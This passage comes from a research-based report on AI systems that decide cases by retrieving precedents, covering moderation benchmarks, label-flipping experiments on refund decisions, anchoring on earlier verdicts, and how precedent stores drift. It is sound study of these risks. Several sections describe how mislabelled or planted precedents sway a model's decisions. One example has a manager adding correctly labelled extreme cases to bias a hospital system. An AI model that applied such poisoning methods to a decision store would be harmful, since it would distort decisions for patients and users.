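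The experiment had no version in which the language model could decide freely, because the precedents wouldn't all fit in one prompt. Its gains therefore come from a design in which a program counts the votes and the model can't overrule the count. The experiment doesn't show how well a system like the hospital's works, where the model can depart from the cases it has read.

### How many precedents to retrieve

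Chen and Zhang also worked out how smaller windows of 1, 3, 5 and 10 cases would have performed, by discarding the marks on cases further down the list. Accuracy did not consistently rise or fall with window size, and neighbouring sizes did not differ significantly, but windows of 1 or 3 gave erratic results. With so few cases, none may carry the right decision, and then even perfect marking can't produce it. A slight change in the ranking can also push the only useful precedent out of the window.

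Accuracy levelled off at three to five cases for some groups, but was still rising at ten for Games. The owner of a case store needs a set of cases with known right answers to find where accuracy levels off.

In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect with a much larger library of precedents. They built their system at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social network also known as RedNote, to sort posts about hostility between men and women into four levels of risk. Nobody marks the precedents. The system retrieves the nearest posts from a library of 40,000, and each counts as a vote if its similarity to the new post reaches a threshold set for that stored post. If none reaches its threshold, the new post goes to a human reviewer, which seems wiser than always following the nearest case.

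Going from four retrieved posts to 16 raised the share of safe posts that the system recognised from 76% to 88%, and the share of risky posts from 73% to 82%. Going on to 24 changed both figures by two points at most. (How many false votes it takes to tip such a count is a separate calculation.)

How each post was described made a bigger difference than the size of the window. Of 2,000 posts, half of them safe, the system sorted about 67% correctly when it compared their raw content. That rose to about 87% when a specially trained model first rewrote each post as a record of its topic, main claim, type of expression and most suspicious phrases. Someone had to choose those headings, as with the hospital's six factors.

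### Who decides what the right answer is?

In all of these results, a decision counts as accurate if it agrees with what the group has already decided. Suppose the moderators of a community routinely remove polite criticism of themselves, although no guideline forbids it. The study would count a participant as wrong for following the guidelines and keeping such a comment, and as correct for following the precedents and removing it. The precedents and the answer key come from the same moderators, so the precedents reflect habits, good and bad, that the guidelines leave out.

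In the toxicity scores, if half of a group rates a post 1 and the other half rates it 5, the right answer is 3, even though nobody chose it.

This kind of agreement can still be useful, since a community may well want its moderators' standards applied consistently by people who don't share them. But a hospital that got the same result would learn only that its system can imitate the ethics committee, not whether the committee's decisions were right.

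In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) used different people's judgments for the precedents and the correct answers. The precedents were decisions by the moderation service of the social network Bluesky. For the correct answers, two of the researchers independently decided whether each test post was harmful, and a third settled disagreements. Of 1,000 posts that Bluesky's service had labelled as violations, they agreed that 83.7% were unsafe.

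Each model received either Bluesky's full written policy or a set of past decisions, and was scored by F1. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged posts that were harmful with the share of harmful posts that the model flagged. On 1,000 random posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, scored 0.60 with the written policy and 0.59 with precedents. Bluesky's live system scored 0.22.

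Fewer than thirty of those random posts were harmful, too few to reveal a small difference. But on two other sets, each with hundreds of harmful posts, the three strongest models' scores with precedents were within 0.03 of their scores with the policy. The precedents, which included images, also made the open model Gemma 4 about 6.5 times slower and roughly tripled the cost and time for the commercial models.

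This comparison may slightly favour written rules, because the researchers labelled the posts using Bluesky's own published categories. Unlike case law grounding, it also let the models decide freely after reading the precedents. People who decided freely in Chen and Zhang's study mostly did not do significantly better than with written rules either. Precedents could therefore have shown no advantage here because the answer key was independent, because the models were not bound by a vote, or both.

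One result seems to count against the idea of retrieval. Majumdar and colleagues tried random precedents, typical ones, and the ones most similar to the new post, and the typical ones worked best. With the most similar ones, the models flagged far too much, often as "rude".

The prompt's contents may explain this. It always included ten precedents for every type of violation, plus ten safe posts from a collection published by verified organisations such as news outlets and government bodies. A harmless joke would therefore appear alongside ten similar jokes that Bluesky had labelled rude, and probably none that it had left alone. A plain nearest-case search over all past decisions, including harmless ones, wouldn't skew the prompt in this way.

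### Rules and precedents together

A system can use both written rules and retrieved precedents. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, measured what five retrieved precedents add when the model already has the complete rules. They used two models, Jev and Laya, which read ordinary text but return a choice or a probability instead of writing an answer.

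One of their tests uses 2,829 pairs of Reddit comments. In each pair, one comment broke a named rule of its community and the other complied. A correct answer names the broken rule or says that the comment broke none. The table shows Jev's results as percentages.

| What Jev received | Correct answers | Violations matched to the right rule | Compliant comments passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the rules | 48.4 | 35.3 | 61.4 |
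| Five precedents | 58.3 | 26.5 | 90.0 |
| All the rules and five precedents | 53.6 | 43.9 | 63.2 |
| (Always answering "no rule broken") | 50.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

Precedents alone give the highest overall score, but mostly because Jev lets more comments through. With only precedents, Jev could choose only among the rules broken in the retrieved cases, or none, and it identified fewer violations than it did with the rules. A community that cares about catching violations would do better to supply both rules and precedents. Adding precedents to the full rules raised Jev's overall score by 5.2 points on these pairs, by 12.4 points in a test on six large communities, and by 22.2 points on a test of Facebook's hate-speech policy.

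A store of precedents that helps one model can harm another. Laya got much less from the same material. Its score fell by 1.4 points in the six communities, rose by 1.4 on the pairs, and rose from 6.2% to 15.5% on the Facebook policy, where it flagged almost everything. In a separate test on about 14,000 tweets, with no written rules, five precedents cut Laya's accuracy at spotting offensive language from 74.5% to 52.9%, because it began to call far more tweets offensive.

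Mazzoni and Failla warn that precedents may reproduce past inconsistency or bias. Their scores would not reveal this, because the precedents and the answers used for scoring come from the same sets of labels.

Developers can also combine rules and cases during training. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) reports that models trained to reason over cases as well as safety rules became safer and refused fewer harmless requests. But the cases shape such a model's weights during training and aren't looked up later, so its owner can't correct one bad precedent by editing a record.

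Editable records are most useful when standards change. Lu and colleagues simulated a policy change that altered the correct risk level of 10,000 of their 50,000 posts. Before the change, their voting system identified 83.9% of posts correctly, averaged over the four risk levels. A model given the written policy but no examples scored about 50%, and a model further trained on labelled posts scored 76.6%. After the change, the voting system scored 82.8% with updated labels in its library, while the model with the written policy fell to about 46% and the trained model to 65.6%.

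The comparison somewhat favours precedents, because expert moderators had already applied the new policy to thousands of stored posts, which gave the voting system a great deal of human judgement that a written policy doesn't contain. The written-policy result also comes from a fairly small open model, Qwen3.5-35B, and a stronger one might have followed the policy better. Even so, relabelling the old cases kept the voting system accurate without retraining.

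### Attempts at professional ethics

Unlike a platform's mistaken removal of a comment, a doctor's breach of confidence can't be undone, and none of the experiments above include decisions of that kind. Two other projects come closer to professional advice but have been tested much less.

Feng and colleagues create precedents rather than waiting for them to accumulate, by varying the facts that their legal experts singled out. For the mobile game company, besides minors, the experts asked about the states it operates in, the data it collects, its terms of service, and whether its advertisers collect data too. GPT-4 wrote three variations on the last point: the advertisers collect no data, collect it separately, or collect it and share it with the company.

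Members of the public will see five responses to each case and rate each response from 1 to 5 for how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same thing. They can also fix cases where the model has written nonsense. Some cases will still make poor precedents because raters don't care about the outcome or the case leaves out a fact they need. The team was still looking for a way to tell when it had enough ratings.

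Matched variations, which are cases that differ in only one fact, can show more clearly than ordinary past decisions which facts affect a judgment. If raters accept specific advice when the advertisers keep their data to themselves, but not when the advertisers share it, the sharing evidently matters. A hospital's files would rarely contain such a pair. Feng and colleagues left testing a set of matched variations, on one model or several, to later work.

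*Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis* (Rauch, 2025) describes ProEthica, which covers engineering ethics, as McLaren's SIROCCO did. ProEthica uses the National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics and past rulings by the society's Board of Ethical Review.

ProEthica searches the rulings by text similarity and also through an ontology, a structured vocabulary of professional roles and related ethical concepts. A search by role could distinguish two rulings about a withheld safety report that might read almost alike, although one concerns a consultant with duties to a private client and the other a city's own engineer. A language model then helps write an analysis that runs from facts, issues and rules to a conclusion, and the system checks the analysis against constraints drawn from professional norms.

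Rauch reports that in early trials ProEthica was better than a language model alone at finding relevant rulings and meeting professional standards, but gives no figures. A proper comparison, using cases annotated by experts, was still in preparation when the paper came out in October 2025.

### An arbitrator trained on past awards

The American Arbitration Association, which runs private proceedings for settling disputes outside court, put an AI arbitrator into service in November 2025. It handles two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents without a hearing. The association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) describes a system trained on its past construction awards and refined with examples labelled by experts. Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025) reports that the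 training used more than 1,500 awards. Both accounts describe training, so the system may rely on past decisions without looking up individual ones for each dispute.

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* follows these steps. The parties submit their claims and evidence, and the system summarises them for the parties to check and correct. It then analyses the main issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the analysis, revises the draft where needed, makes the decision and issues the award. The parties never see the analysis or the draft, so only the arbitrator can notice if the system relied on a bad comparison with earlier disputes.

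The association claims savings of 20 to 25% in time and 35 to 45% in cost, but these figures don't measure the quality of the decisions. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that the association expects to extend the tool to consumer and employment disputes. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reported in May 2026 that the system had produced no awards by that March, partly because both sides must agree to use it. At that point there was no record of how often human arbitrators accept its drafts or how often they should accept them.

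## What does a language model take from the precedents it is shown?

Either the facts of a precedent or its label could change a language model's answer. A wrong label in the store is dangerous if the hospital's model mostly copies labels, but matters less if the model mostly compares facts and then applies the written rules. Ordinary accuracy scores can't distinguish these two behaviors, because the label fits the facts in most records.

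Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, separated the two parts by changing one and keeping the other fixed. Their cases are requests for refunds, repairs and insurance payments, so applying the results to ethics is an extrapolation. But many of the requests depend on how a vague word applies, such as whether a problem is "minor".

### A refund for lukewarm showers

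In one request, a guest has rented a flat through Airbnb for five nights, and the hot water runs out after about ten minutes of showering. The guest complained on the first day, with a video as evidence. According to the host, the flat has a small tank that needs an hour to refill. The policy, which the researchers paraphrased, covers advertised amenities that don't work but excludes minor inconveniences.

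The researchers gave the policy and the request to the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They then added three precedents, each a near-copy of the request with a few facts changed. In one set, the changes called for denial: the shower head sprayed slightly to one side, the guests emptied the tank by leaving the tap on for an hour, or the complaint came three weeks after checkout with no evidence. In the other set, the changes called for approval: the host cancelled the day before, there was no hot water at all during a winter stay, or there was no running water.

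| Precedents in the prompt | Refund approved |
|---|---|
| None | 3 of 6 times |
| Three weak claims, labelled DENY | 0 of 6 |
| The same weak claims, labelled APPROVE | 6 of 6 |
| The same weak claims, no labels | 6 of 6 |
| Three strong claims, no labels | 0 of 6 |

Changing the labels on the weak claims from DENY to APPROVE reversed the model's decision, although the facts and the policy stayed the same. The facts of the precedents worked in the opposite direction, by making the new claim look less serious in comparison. When the precedents involved guests who had no water at all, the model described ten minutes of hot water as "a minor inconvenience" in one of its written reasons.

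### Measuring the two effects

The full experiment covered 65 requests under nine public policies, including those of eBay, Steam, Southwest Airlines and the US tax authority. Write $a(s, l)$ for the share of decisions that approve the request when the precedents' facts favour side $s$ and their labels are $l$. The label effect $L$ is approval with APPROVE labels minus approval with DENY labels, averaged over the two sets of facts. The facts contrast $F$ is approval next to strong claims minus approval next to weak ones, both without labels:

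$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(a(\text{strong}, \text{APPROVE}) - a(\text{strong}, \text{DENY})\big) + \big(a(\text{weak}, \text{APPROVE}) - a(\text{weak}, \text{DENY})\big)\Big]$$

$$F = a(\text{strong}, \text{none}) - a(\text{weak}, \text{none})$$

A model that decided purely by the written rules would score zero on both. DeepSeek's approval rates, in percent, were as follows.

| Facts of the three precedents | Labelled DENY | No labels | Labelled APPROVE |
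|---|---|---|---|
| Strong claims | 6.4 | 34.6 | 40.0 |
| Weak claims | 32.1 | 58.5 | 76.7 |

The labels make a difference of 33.6 points next to strong claims and 44.6 points next to weak ones, so $L$, the average, is 39.1 points. $F$ is −23.8 points. $L$ was positive and $F$ was negative under all nine policies.

DeepSeek approved 51.5% of the time when shown no precedents, but only 40.0% of the time when shown three strong claims correctly labeled APPROVE. A developer who adds a few clear approvals to make a system more generous could therefore make it stricter.

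### Which models follow the labels?

Yao and colleagues repeated the test on small, medium and large models from both Anthropic (Claude) and OpenAI (GPT), six in all. Many of the original near-copies fall under a different rule from the request, for example because the host cancels. The researchers also wrote a second set of "same-rule" copies, which change only the facts that make the request a close call. The table gives both effects in percentage points, with brackets around results that the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

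| Model | $L$, original | $L$, same-rule | $F$, original | $F$, same-rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | +51.9 | −23.8 | (−12.1) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (small) | +28.2 | +31.3 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (middle) | +11.0 | +23.1 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (large) | (−4.4) | (−3.6) | −19.0 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna (small) | +23.3 | +36.4 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (middle) | (+3.8) | (+2.3) | −12.8 | −25.1 |
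| GPT-6.1 Sol (large) | (−3.1) | −7.9 | −27.2 | −41.0 |

Four of the seven models followed the labels. Opus and Terra showed no detectable label effect, and Sol moved slightly away from the labels in the same-rule test.

The choice of requests complicates the comparison. The researchers started with 310 and kept the 65 that DeepSeek approved in one to three of four tries, so these are close calls for DeepSeek but not necessarily for the other models. Without precedents, Sol agreed with a panel of human annotators in 94.9% of its decisions on the requests the panel had judged. Sol's decisions rarely varied, so a label may have had less chance to change them. But they weren't fixed, since the facts of the precedents moved Sol by 27 to 41 points on the same requests.

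Even for DeepSeek, four tries were only a rough test of whether the model was split on a request. When the researchers ran each of the 65 requests 34 more times without precedents, only 24 stayed between 25% and 75% approval. The label effect was 35.1 points on those 24 and 41.5 points on the rest, so it isn't confined to requests on which the model is evenly split.

Telling the model to disregard the labels only partly reduced their effect. The basic prompt already included an instruction to apply the written criteria. In one test, adding a warning that past decisions may have been recorded wrongly and that the criteria determine the answer reduced DeepSeek's label effect from 39.0 to 21.8 points. A blunter instruction not to rely on recorded decisions reduced it only to 29.1. In a separate test on invented policies, the effect was 37.5 points when DeepSeek reasoned in writing before answering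 and 55.1 when it did not.

### Why would an approved case lower approvals?

Yao and colleagues offer two explanations for the negative facts contrast. One is discriminative inference, in which the model uses the strong precedents to identify what the new request lacks. Suppose the hospital's system retrieves three cases in which a patient had a gun and was on his way to the victim's house. The doctor's patient has no gun and is at home. The model may distinguish the cases carelessly, treating those differences as reasons for the doctor to stay silent even though no rule requires a gun.

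The other explanation is a contrast bias. After the model is shown three cases with guns, its standard for "serious" rises, so a history of hitting a former partner no longer seems to meet it.

The researchers used the annotators' answers to try to tell the two explanations apart. A model that picks out meaningful differences might behave differently on requests that deserve approval than on requests that don't. DeepSeek's facts contrast was about −25 points in both groups, which fits either explanation.

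An older experiment lends some support to contrast. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had models score how well passages answered a search query, several passages at a time. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave the same passages lower scores after excellent passages than after irrelevant ones. The earlier passages weren't near-copies with one fact changed, so comparing them with the later ones didn't give the models a short list of missing features. However, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 showed the pattern only in the shortest batches and weakly reversed it in the longest.

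Whichever explanation is right, the cases in a store could still do harm if their labels were deleted. A planted record could also do harm with a correct label, and a label check would not catch it. For example, a manager who wanted the hospital to keep more confidences could, with some models, add extreme cases correctly labelled "warn".

### When a search picks the cases

In the tests so far, the researchers chose the precedents by hand. To see how much the effects depend on how closely the precedents match the request, they also showed DeepSeek precedents written for a different request under the same policy. The label effect dropped from 39.6 points to 6.3, which they could not distinguish from zero. The facts contrast shrank less, from −30.3 to −16.7.

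The researchers then put all 780 near-copies into a store and used a keyword search to retrieve three for each request. For 61 of the 65 requests, all three were near-copies of that request. When the researchers flipped every label in the store, DeepSeek's approval rate moved 24.9 points towards the flipped labels. When they also removed each request's own near-copies from the store, the rate still moved 15.6 points. Opus's and Sol's approval rates did not detectably move.

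These shifts are smaller than the 71.0-point difference between three APPROVE labels and three DENY labels on the same retrieved cases, probably because a search can return a mix of labels. Flipping two approvals and one denial gives one approval and two denials, which is a smaller change than switching from three approvals to three denials.

The two large models, Opus and Sol, made worse decisions with correctly labelled precedents than with none. Three annotators had judged 40 of the requests from the policy alone and reached a clear answer on 39. Retrieving correctly labelled precedents cut agreement with the annotators by 19.7 points for Opus and 15.4 for Sol. Flipping the labels restored 12.0 of the points Opus had lost, but it lowered DeepSeek's agreement by 23.9 points.

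So the precedents harmed Opus's and Sol's answers in a way that checking the labels would not have prevented. But the annotators' answers are an imperfect standard, because the policy didn't directly settle 35 of the 40 requests. The store was also unlike a hospital's files, since it held a dozen near-copies of every request, all written for the study. Nobody has yet run the test on records of real requests.

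### Earlier experiments with wrong labels

Researchers had been changing the labels on examples in prompts for years, with results that seemed to conflict. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues gave models 16 solved examples of a task, such as spotting hate speech, and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 points. The models seemed to use the examples mainly to learn what the inputs looked like, which answers were possible and how to format them.

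A year later, *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reported that this depends on the model. The researchers, at Google, flipped every label in the examples, so that "positive" became "negative", and scored the models' answers against the true labels. Small models mostly ignored the flip. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% correct to 22.5%, far below chance, because it followed the flipped labels. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%, but versions further trained to follow instructions never fell below chance.

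In that study the larger models followed false labels more, whereas the largest models in Yao's study followed them least. One important difference is that the 2023 prompts contained no written rule, so a model could reasonably take consistently reversed examples as the definition of the task. Yao's prompts included an instruction to decide by the written criteria, so copying a label was a mistake. The newer models have also had much more training. No experiment has separated the effect of the prompts from the effect of the training.

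Much of the remaining disagreement is explained by how close the examples are to the test item. Min and colleagues drew their examples at random, but a case store retrieves the nearest ones. *Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) compared the two and found that random labels did much more damage on the nearest examples. When the test item itself was included among the examples with a wrong label, two open models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, repeated that label 74% and 82% of the time. The paper calls this the copying effect, and DeepSeek's drop from 39.6 points to 6.3 with another request's precedents is consistent with it.

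Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, measured how much wrong labels harm current models that choose from a fixed list of answers, on tasks that included sorting customer questions and legal clauses. Bodner gave 30% of the stored examples a plausible wrong label and retrieved the nearest examples for each item. Jev, the model from Mazzoni and Failla's moderation tests, lost 7.0 points of accuracy, and six other models lost 12.6 on average. Jev lost 15.5 points on items where it had been unsure and 5.3 where it had been confident. Deleting correct examples did 13.1 points less harm than mislabelling them, so it is better to remove a case with a doubtful label than to keep it.

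### Anchoring on earlier judgments

A case store can also return an earlier decision on the same case, for example when a patient appeals or a doctor asks again. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 441 commercial messages that people had sorted into three classes, one of which was prohibited content.

An older classifier had mislabeled 222 of the messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these when it judged them without the old label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included that label and presented the message as a revision. The researchers gave the other 219 messages a false earlier label. GPT-4.1 judged 167 of these correctly when it wasn't shown the false label, but switched to that label on 17 of the 167 when it was. A warning to ignore such information reduced the average loss of accuracy on this task to zero. In a separate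 test of scoring a summary from 0 to 5, the same kind of warning didn't reduce the shift in scores.

Earlier judgments of other items also affect a model's verdict. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had twelve models judge code, forum comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after a history of 5 to 50 earlier judgments. The history changed the model's usual verdict in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history. The average effect was about twice as strong on items where the model's verdicts in fresh conversations varied most. Five earlier judgments had about as much effect as 50.

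Temkit describes the effect as a pull towards the earlier verdicts, but the detailed figures show the opposite for rejections. The share of "no" verdicts fell by 11 points after a history of mostly "no" and by 10 after a balanced history. After a history of mostly "yes", the share of "yes" verdicts rose by 5 points. All three histories made the models more lenient, and the mostly "no" history had the largest effect. For example, one comment called a company terrible and said its chief executive should be ashamed. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected it in all ten fresh conversations and accepted it in all ten with a history of mostly "no".

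The rejected items in those histories were actually bad, so this could again be a contrast effect from the facts, in which a threat or a slur makes the next rude comment look mild. Temkit changed facts and verdicts together, so the experiment can't confirm that. It does include judgements about acceptable speech, which are closer to questions of value than judgements about refunds are.

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, isolated the verdict's effect by changing only the model's own recorded answer, yes or no, to a question such as "Is chess a sport?" and measuring how that changed its answer to a second question about chess. In all 22 open models, removing one direction from the model's internal activity eliminated at least 83% of the effect. But how a model used that direction varied with its size and training, and in one model a different standing instruction reversed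 it. The owner of an open model might someday reduce label-following by removing this direction, though nobody has tried it on retrieved precedents.

### Testing the model in use

Precedents influence these models without fully determining their answers, and the strength of that influence can differ a lot between models from the same company. Averaged over both sets of near-copies, the label effect in Claude Opus was 33.7 points lower than in Claude Haiku. The owner of a case store therefore has to measure resistance to false labels on the model the system runs, and again after every change of model. Case law grounding is also vulnerable, because it uses a program that counts labels, including false ones.

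The hospital can use Yao and colleagues' procedure as the test. It would first collect requests for which its own model, shown no precedents, approves disclosure in 25% to 75% of tries. This also avoids the study's reliance on DeepSeek's close calls. The ethics committee would then write near-copies of each request, some with facts that clearly call for a warning and some with facts that clearly don't. The hospital would run every request with the labels set to "warn", set to "keep confidence" and removed. Finally, it would flip the labels in a copy of the store and let the real search choose cases from it. The comparison across Claude and GPT took 2,730 decisions per model, a small number for an automated system. Writing the near-copies would take most of the effort.

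The hospital would need to check the results request by request before passing a model, because shifts in opposite directions can average out to near zero. In the same-rule test, APPROVE labels raised Opus's approval rate on 11 requests and lowered it on 20, and these shifts largely cancelled out.

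## How does a body of precedents drift when nobody attacks it?

If a system keeps its own decisions and uses them as precedents later, its case store can drift far from where it started, even if every label is honest and every decision follows the nearest precedent.

### A boundary that moves

Suppose a platform scores posts for severity from 0 to 10. It starts with two precedents, a post at 2 that it allowed and a post at 8 that it removed. Each new post gets the same decision as its nearest precedent and then joins the store. The boundary $b$ between allowing and removing lies halfway between the most severe post allowed so far, $a$, and the mildest post removed so far, $r$:

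$$b = \frac{a + r}{2}.$$

The boundary starts at 5. The system allows a post at 4.9 because it is slightly closer to 2 than to 8. That raises $a$ to 4.9 and the boundary to 6.45. The next post, at 6.4, is now below the boundary, so the system allows it too, and the boundary moves to 7.2. The system would now allow a post at 7, which it would have removed at the start.

If a post at 5.1 had come first, the system would have removed it, and the boundary would have fallen to 3.55. The same three posts can all stay up or all come down, depending on their order.

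| Order of arrival | Decisions | Boundary afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9, 6.4, 5.1 | allow, allow, allow | 7.2 |
| 5.1, 4.9, 6.4 | remove, remove, remove | 3.45 |

Only posts between $a$ and $r$ can move the boundary. Each one narrows that gap, by a quarter on average if severities are evenly spread, so the early ones tend to move the boundary most and it eventually settles. Over many runs it settles at 5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. Two platforms with the same rule and founding precedents can therefore treat the same post differently because of which posts happened to arrive early.

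A stricter reading of the founding precedents would still have allowed this drift. Under the result model, those precedents settle only posts at 2 or below and at 8 or above, and the boundary moves only among the cases they left open. If the system didn't store its own decisions, the boundary would stay at 5.

### From a jar of poison to a motor car

Precedents in New York drifted in a similar way over 64 years. The legal scholar Edward Levi discussed the example in 1949, and *The Law as a Learning System* (Rissland and Collins, 1986) analysed it as a case of machine learning.

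In the early nineteenth century, a manufacturer owed nothing to an injured customer who had bought the product from someone else. An exception began in 1852 with *Thomas v. Winchester*. A manufacturer had put belladonna in a jar labelled as dandelion extract, and the jar passed through two druggists before Mrs Thomas took some and became seriously ill. The court let her and her husband recover damages from the manufacturer because a mislabelled poison was "imminently dangerous", like a loaded gun in the hands of a child.

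The opinion, which CALI's *Developments in Tort Law and Early Products Liability Law* reprints, also gave an example outside the exception. A man who builds a wagon badly owes nothing to someone who hires it from a later owner and is riding in it when it overturns.

Later judges had to decide which other products were like the poison.

| Year | Case | Product | Maker liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1852 | *Thomas v. Winchester* | mislabelled belladonna | yes |
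| 1870 | *Loop v. Litchfield* | balance wheel | no |
| 1873 | *Losee v. Clute* | steam boiler | no |
| 1882 | *Devlin v. Smith* | painter's scaffold | yes |
| 1908 | *Torgesen v. Schultz* | bottle of aerated water | yes |
| 1909 | *Statler v. Ray Manufacturing* | coffee urn | yes |
| 1916 | *MacPherson v. Buick* | car | yes |

By 1909 the category had become hard to apply consistently. A coffee urn, like a steam boiler, is dangerous only if someone makes it badly, yet the court put one in the category and left the other out. In 1915 a federal court was still trying to keep the old distinction, with dynamite and bottles of aerated water on one side and carriages and automobiles on the other.

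A year later New York's highest court let a man recover damages from Buick after he was injured in a defective car he had bought from a dealer. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that a product is a thing of danger if it is reasonably certain to put life at risk when negligently made. The exception now covered cars, the modern version of the wagon that the 1852 opinion had excluded.

Rissland and Collins compare this history to an algorithm that keeps two descriptions of a concept, the narrowest and the broadest that fit the cases so far. A positive case widens the narrow description, and a negative case narrows the broad one. The two descriptions work like $a$ and $r$ on the severity scale.

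But that algorithm assumes that a correct concept exists and that the descriptions will converge on it. The New York judges were changing the concept as they decided cases. They needed a new category, things dangerous if defective, and cars switched from negative examples to positive ones.

The result became part of the basis of modern consumer protection, so drift can be beneficial. Cardozo also announced the new principle in public, where other judges and legislators could challenge it. A precedent store that extends its cases by similarity can move from mislabeled belladonna to a defective Buick without anyone writing an opinion that states the new principle.

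### Distinguishing and overruling

Economists have modelled when changes of this kind improve the law. *The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2006) uses the example of a court deciding whether the owner of a dog that bit someone should have leashed it. The right decision depends on two facts, how aggressive the dog was and how crowded the place was. Each runs from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, and the owner ought to pay if their sum is at least 1.

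The first judge hears a dispute about only the dog's aggressiveness, and so sets a threshold on that. A later judge has to accept the threshold but can distinguish a new case by considering how crowded the place was. The owner of a gentle dog might then have to pay for a bite on a playground, and the owner of a fierce one might be excused for a bite in a forest.

Judges in the model dislike all mistakes, though not equally. Let $w$ be the weight that a judge puts on mistakes against owners, with the remaining $1-w$ on mistakes against victims. The first judge, with weight $w_1$, sets the aggressiveness threshold at $w_1$. After a second judge with weight $w_2$ adds the crowd, the share of cases that the rule gets wrong is

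$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[w_1^2 + (1-w_1)^2\big]\,\big[w_2^2 + (1-w_2)^2\big].$$

The last bracket is at most 1, so bringing in a relevant fact cannot increase the total number of mistakes, however biased the second judge is.

Overruling has no such guarantee. *Overruling and the instability of law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2007) uses nearly the same model, except that the later judge discards the old threshold and sets a new one based on aggressiveness alone. Putting sample weights into the formulas shows the difference.

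| What the judges do | Owners wrongly excused | Owners wrongly charged | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| An even-handed judge ($w = 0.5$) sets the first threshold | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| A second even-handed judge adds the crowd | 6.25% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| A pro-owner judge ($w = 0.8$) adds the crowd instead | 16% | 1% | 17% |
| The pro-owner judge overrules instead | 32% | 2% | 34% |

In the third row, the rule makes fewer mistakes than the first threshold did, but nearly all of them now hurt victims. Distinguishing can therefore make things worse if society minds those mistakes most. Gennaioli and Shleifer prove that it still helps on average, provided that changing the law takes judges little effort. They call this the Cardozo Theorem, after the judge in *MacPherson*, who wrote in 1921 that judges' eccentricities balance one another. The law becomes fully efficient only under much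 stricter conditions, including that every judge is unbiased.

The model's conclusions depend mostly on two assumptions, and a case store may satisfy neither. First, pro-owner and pro-victim judges are equally common, so their biases cancel out over many possible histories. If one language model decides every case, the same bias enters each time. Second, judges can add only facts that matter. Some of Yao and colleagues' results suggest that language models can treat a missing detail as important when no rule mentions it, and a distinction based on such a detail adds no precision.

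Overruling also makes the law unstable. A judge whose preferred threshold is $w$ replaces an existing threshold $A$ if

$$(A - w)^2 \geq 2k,$$

where $k$ is the effort of changing the law. Suppose that there are three kinds of judge, who prefer 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If $k$ is 0.2, nobody ever overrules anybody. At 0.05 the two extremes overrule each other, and the law swings between 0.2 and 0.8 unless an even-handed judge happened to go first. At 0.04 every judge overrules the other two kinds, and the law never settles.

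Relabelling an old case in a database takes a few seconds, so $k$ is close to zero there unless the owner raises it. If two data guardians with opposite views take turns at the hospital, and each can relabel the store, its labels may swing in the same way.

There is some evidence that precedents restrain real judges. Lindquist and Cross studied votes in four US appeals courts between 1984 and 1988 and found that judges' ideology mattered more where no earlier decision existed. If that holds generally, who happens to decide a question matters most the first time, and that decision then constrains later judges.

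### When courts copy one another

Agreement among precedents is weaker evidence that they are right if the later ones copied the earlier ones. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Tamuz review the theory of information cascades, in which people watch what others decide and at some point stop using their own knowledge. From then on, their decisions add no information.

Suppose that each court's own reading of a legal question is right 70% of the time, and that it sees what earlier courts decided but not why. If the first two courts agree, the third does best to follow them even when its own reading differs, because that is two readings against one. The fourth court is in the same position, and so is every court after it. If the first two disagree, their decisions cancel out and the next two start afresh. The chance that the courts end up copying a wrong answer is

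$$\frac{0.3^2}{0.3^2 + 0.7^2} \approx 0.155.$$

If thirteen courts decided independently, the majority would be wrong only about 6% of the time. But in the cascade, thirteen matching decisions may contain no more information than the first two.

Daughety and Reinganum (1999) built a model of this kind for appeals courts in *Stampede to Judgment*. Each court has some private information about how the supreme court would read the law, and can see what other appeals courts have decided. As decisions pile up, later courts rely less on their own information. They give the example of a provision that six US appeals courts had found constitutional before the Supreme Court struck it down.

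That correction was unusual, because higher courts seldom review a question on which the lower courts agree. They also have little capacity to do so. The Supreme Court decided 68 argued cases in each of its 2023 and 2024 terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026). A hospital that sent only split votes to a human reviewer would similarly miss errors on which the votes agreed.

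Judges may also follow a well-known opinion for consistency, even if they doubt it. In Shadmehr, Shahshahani and Cameron's model (*Coordination and Innovation in Judiciaries*), judges give too much weight to interpretations that the whole judiciary can see, because those are the easiest to coordinate on.

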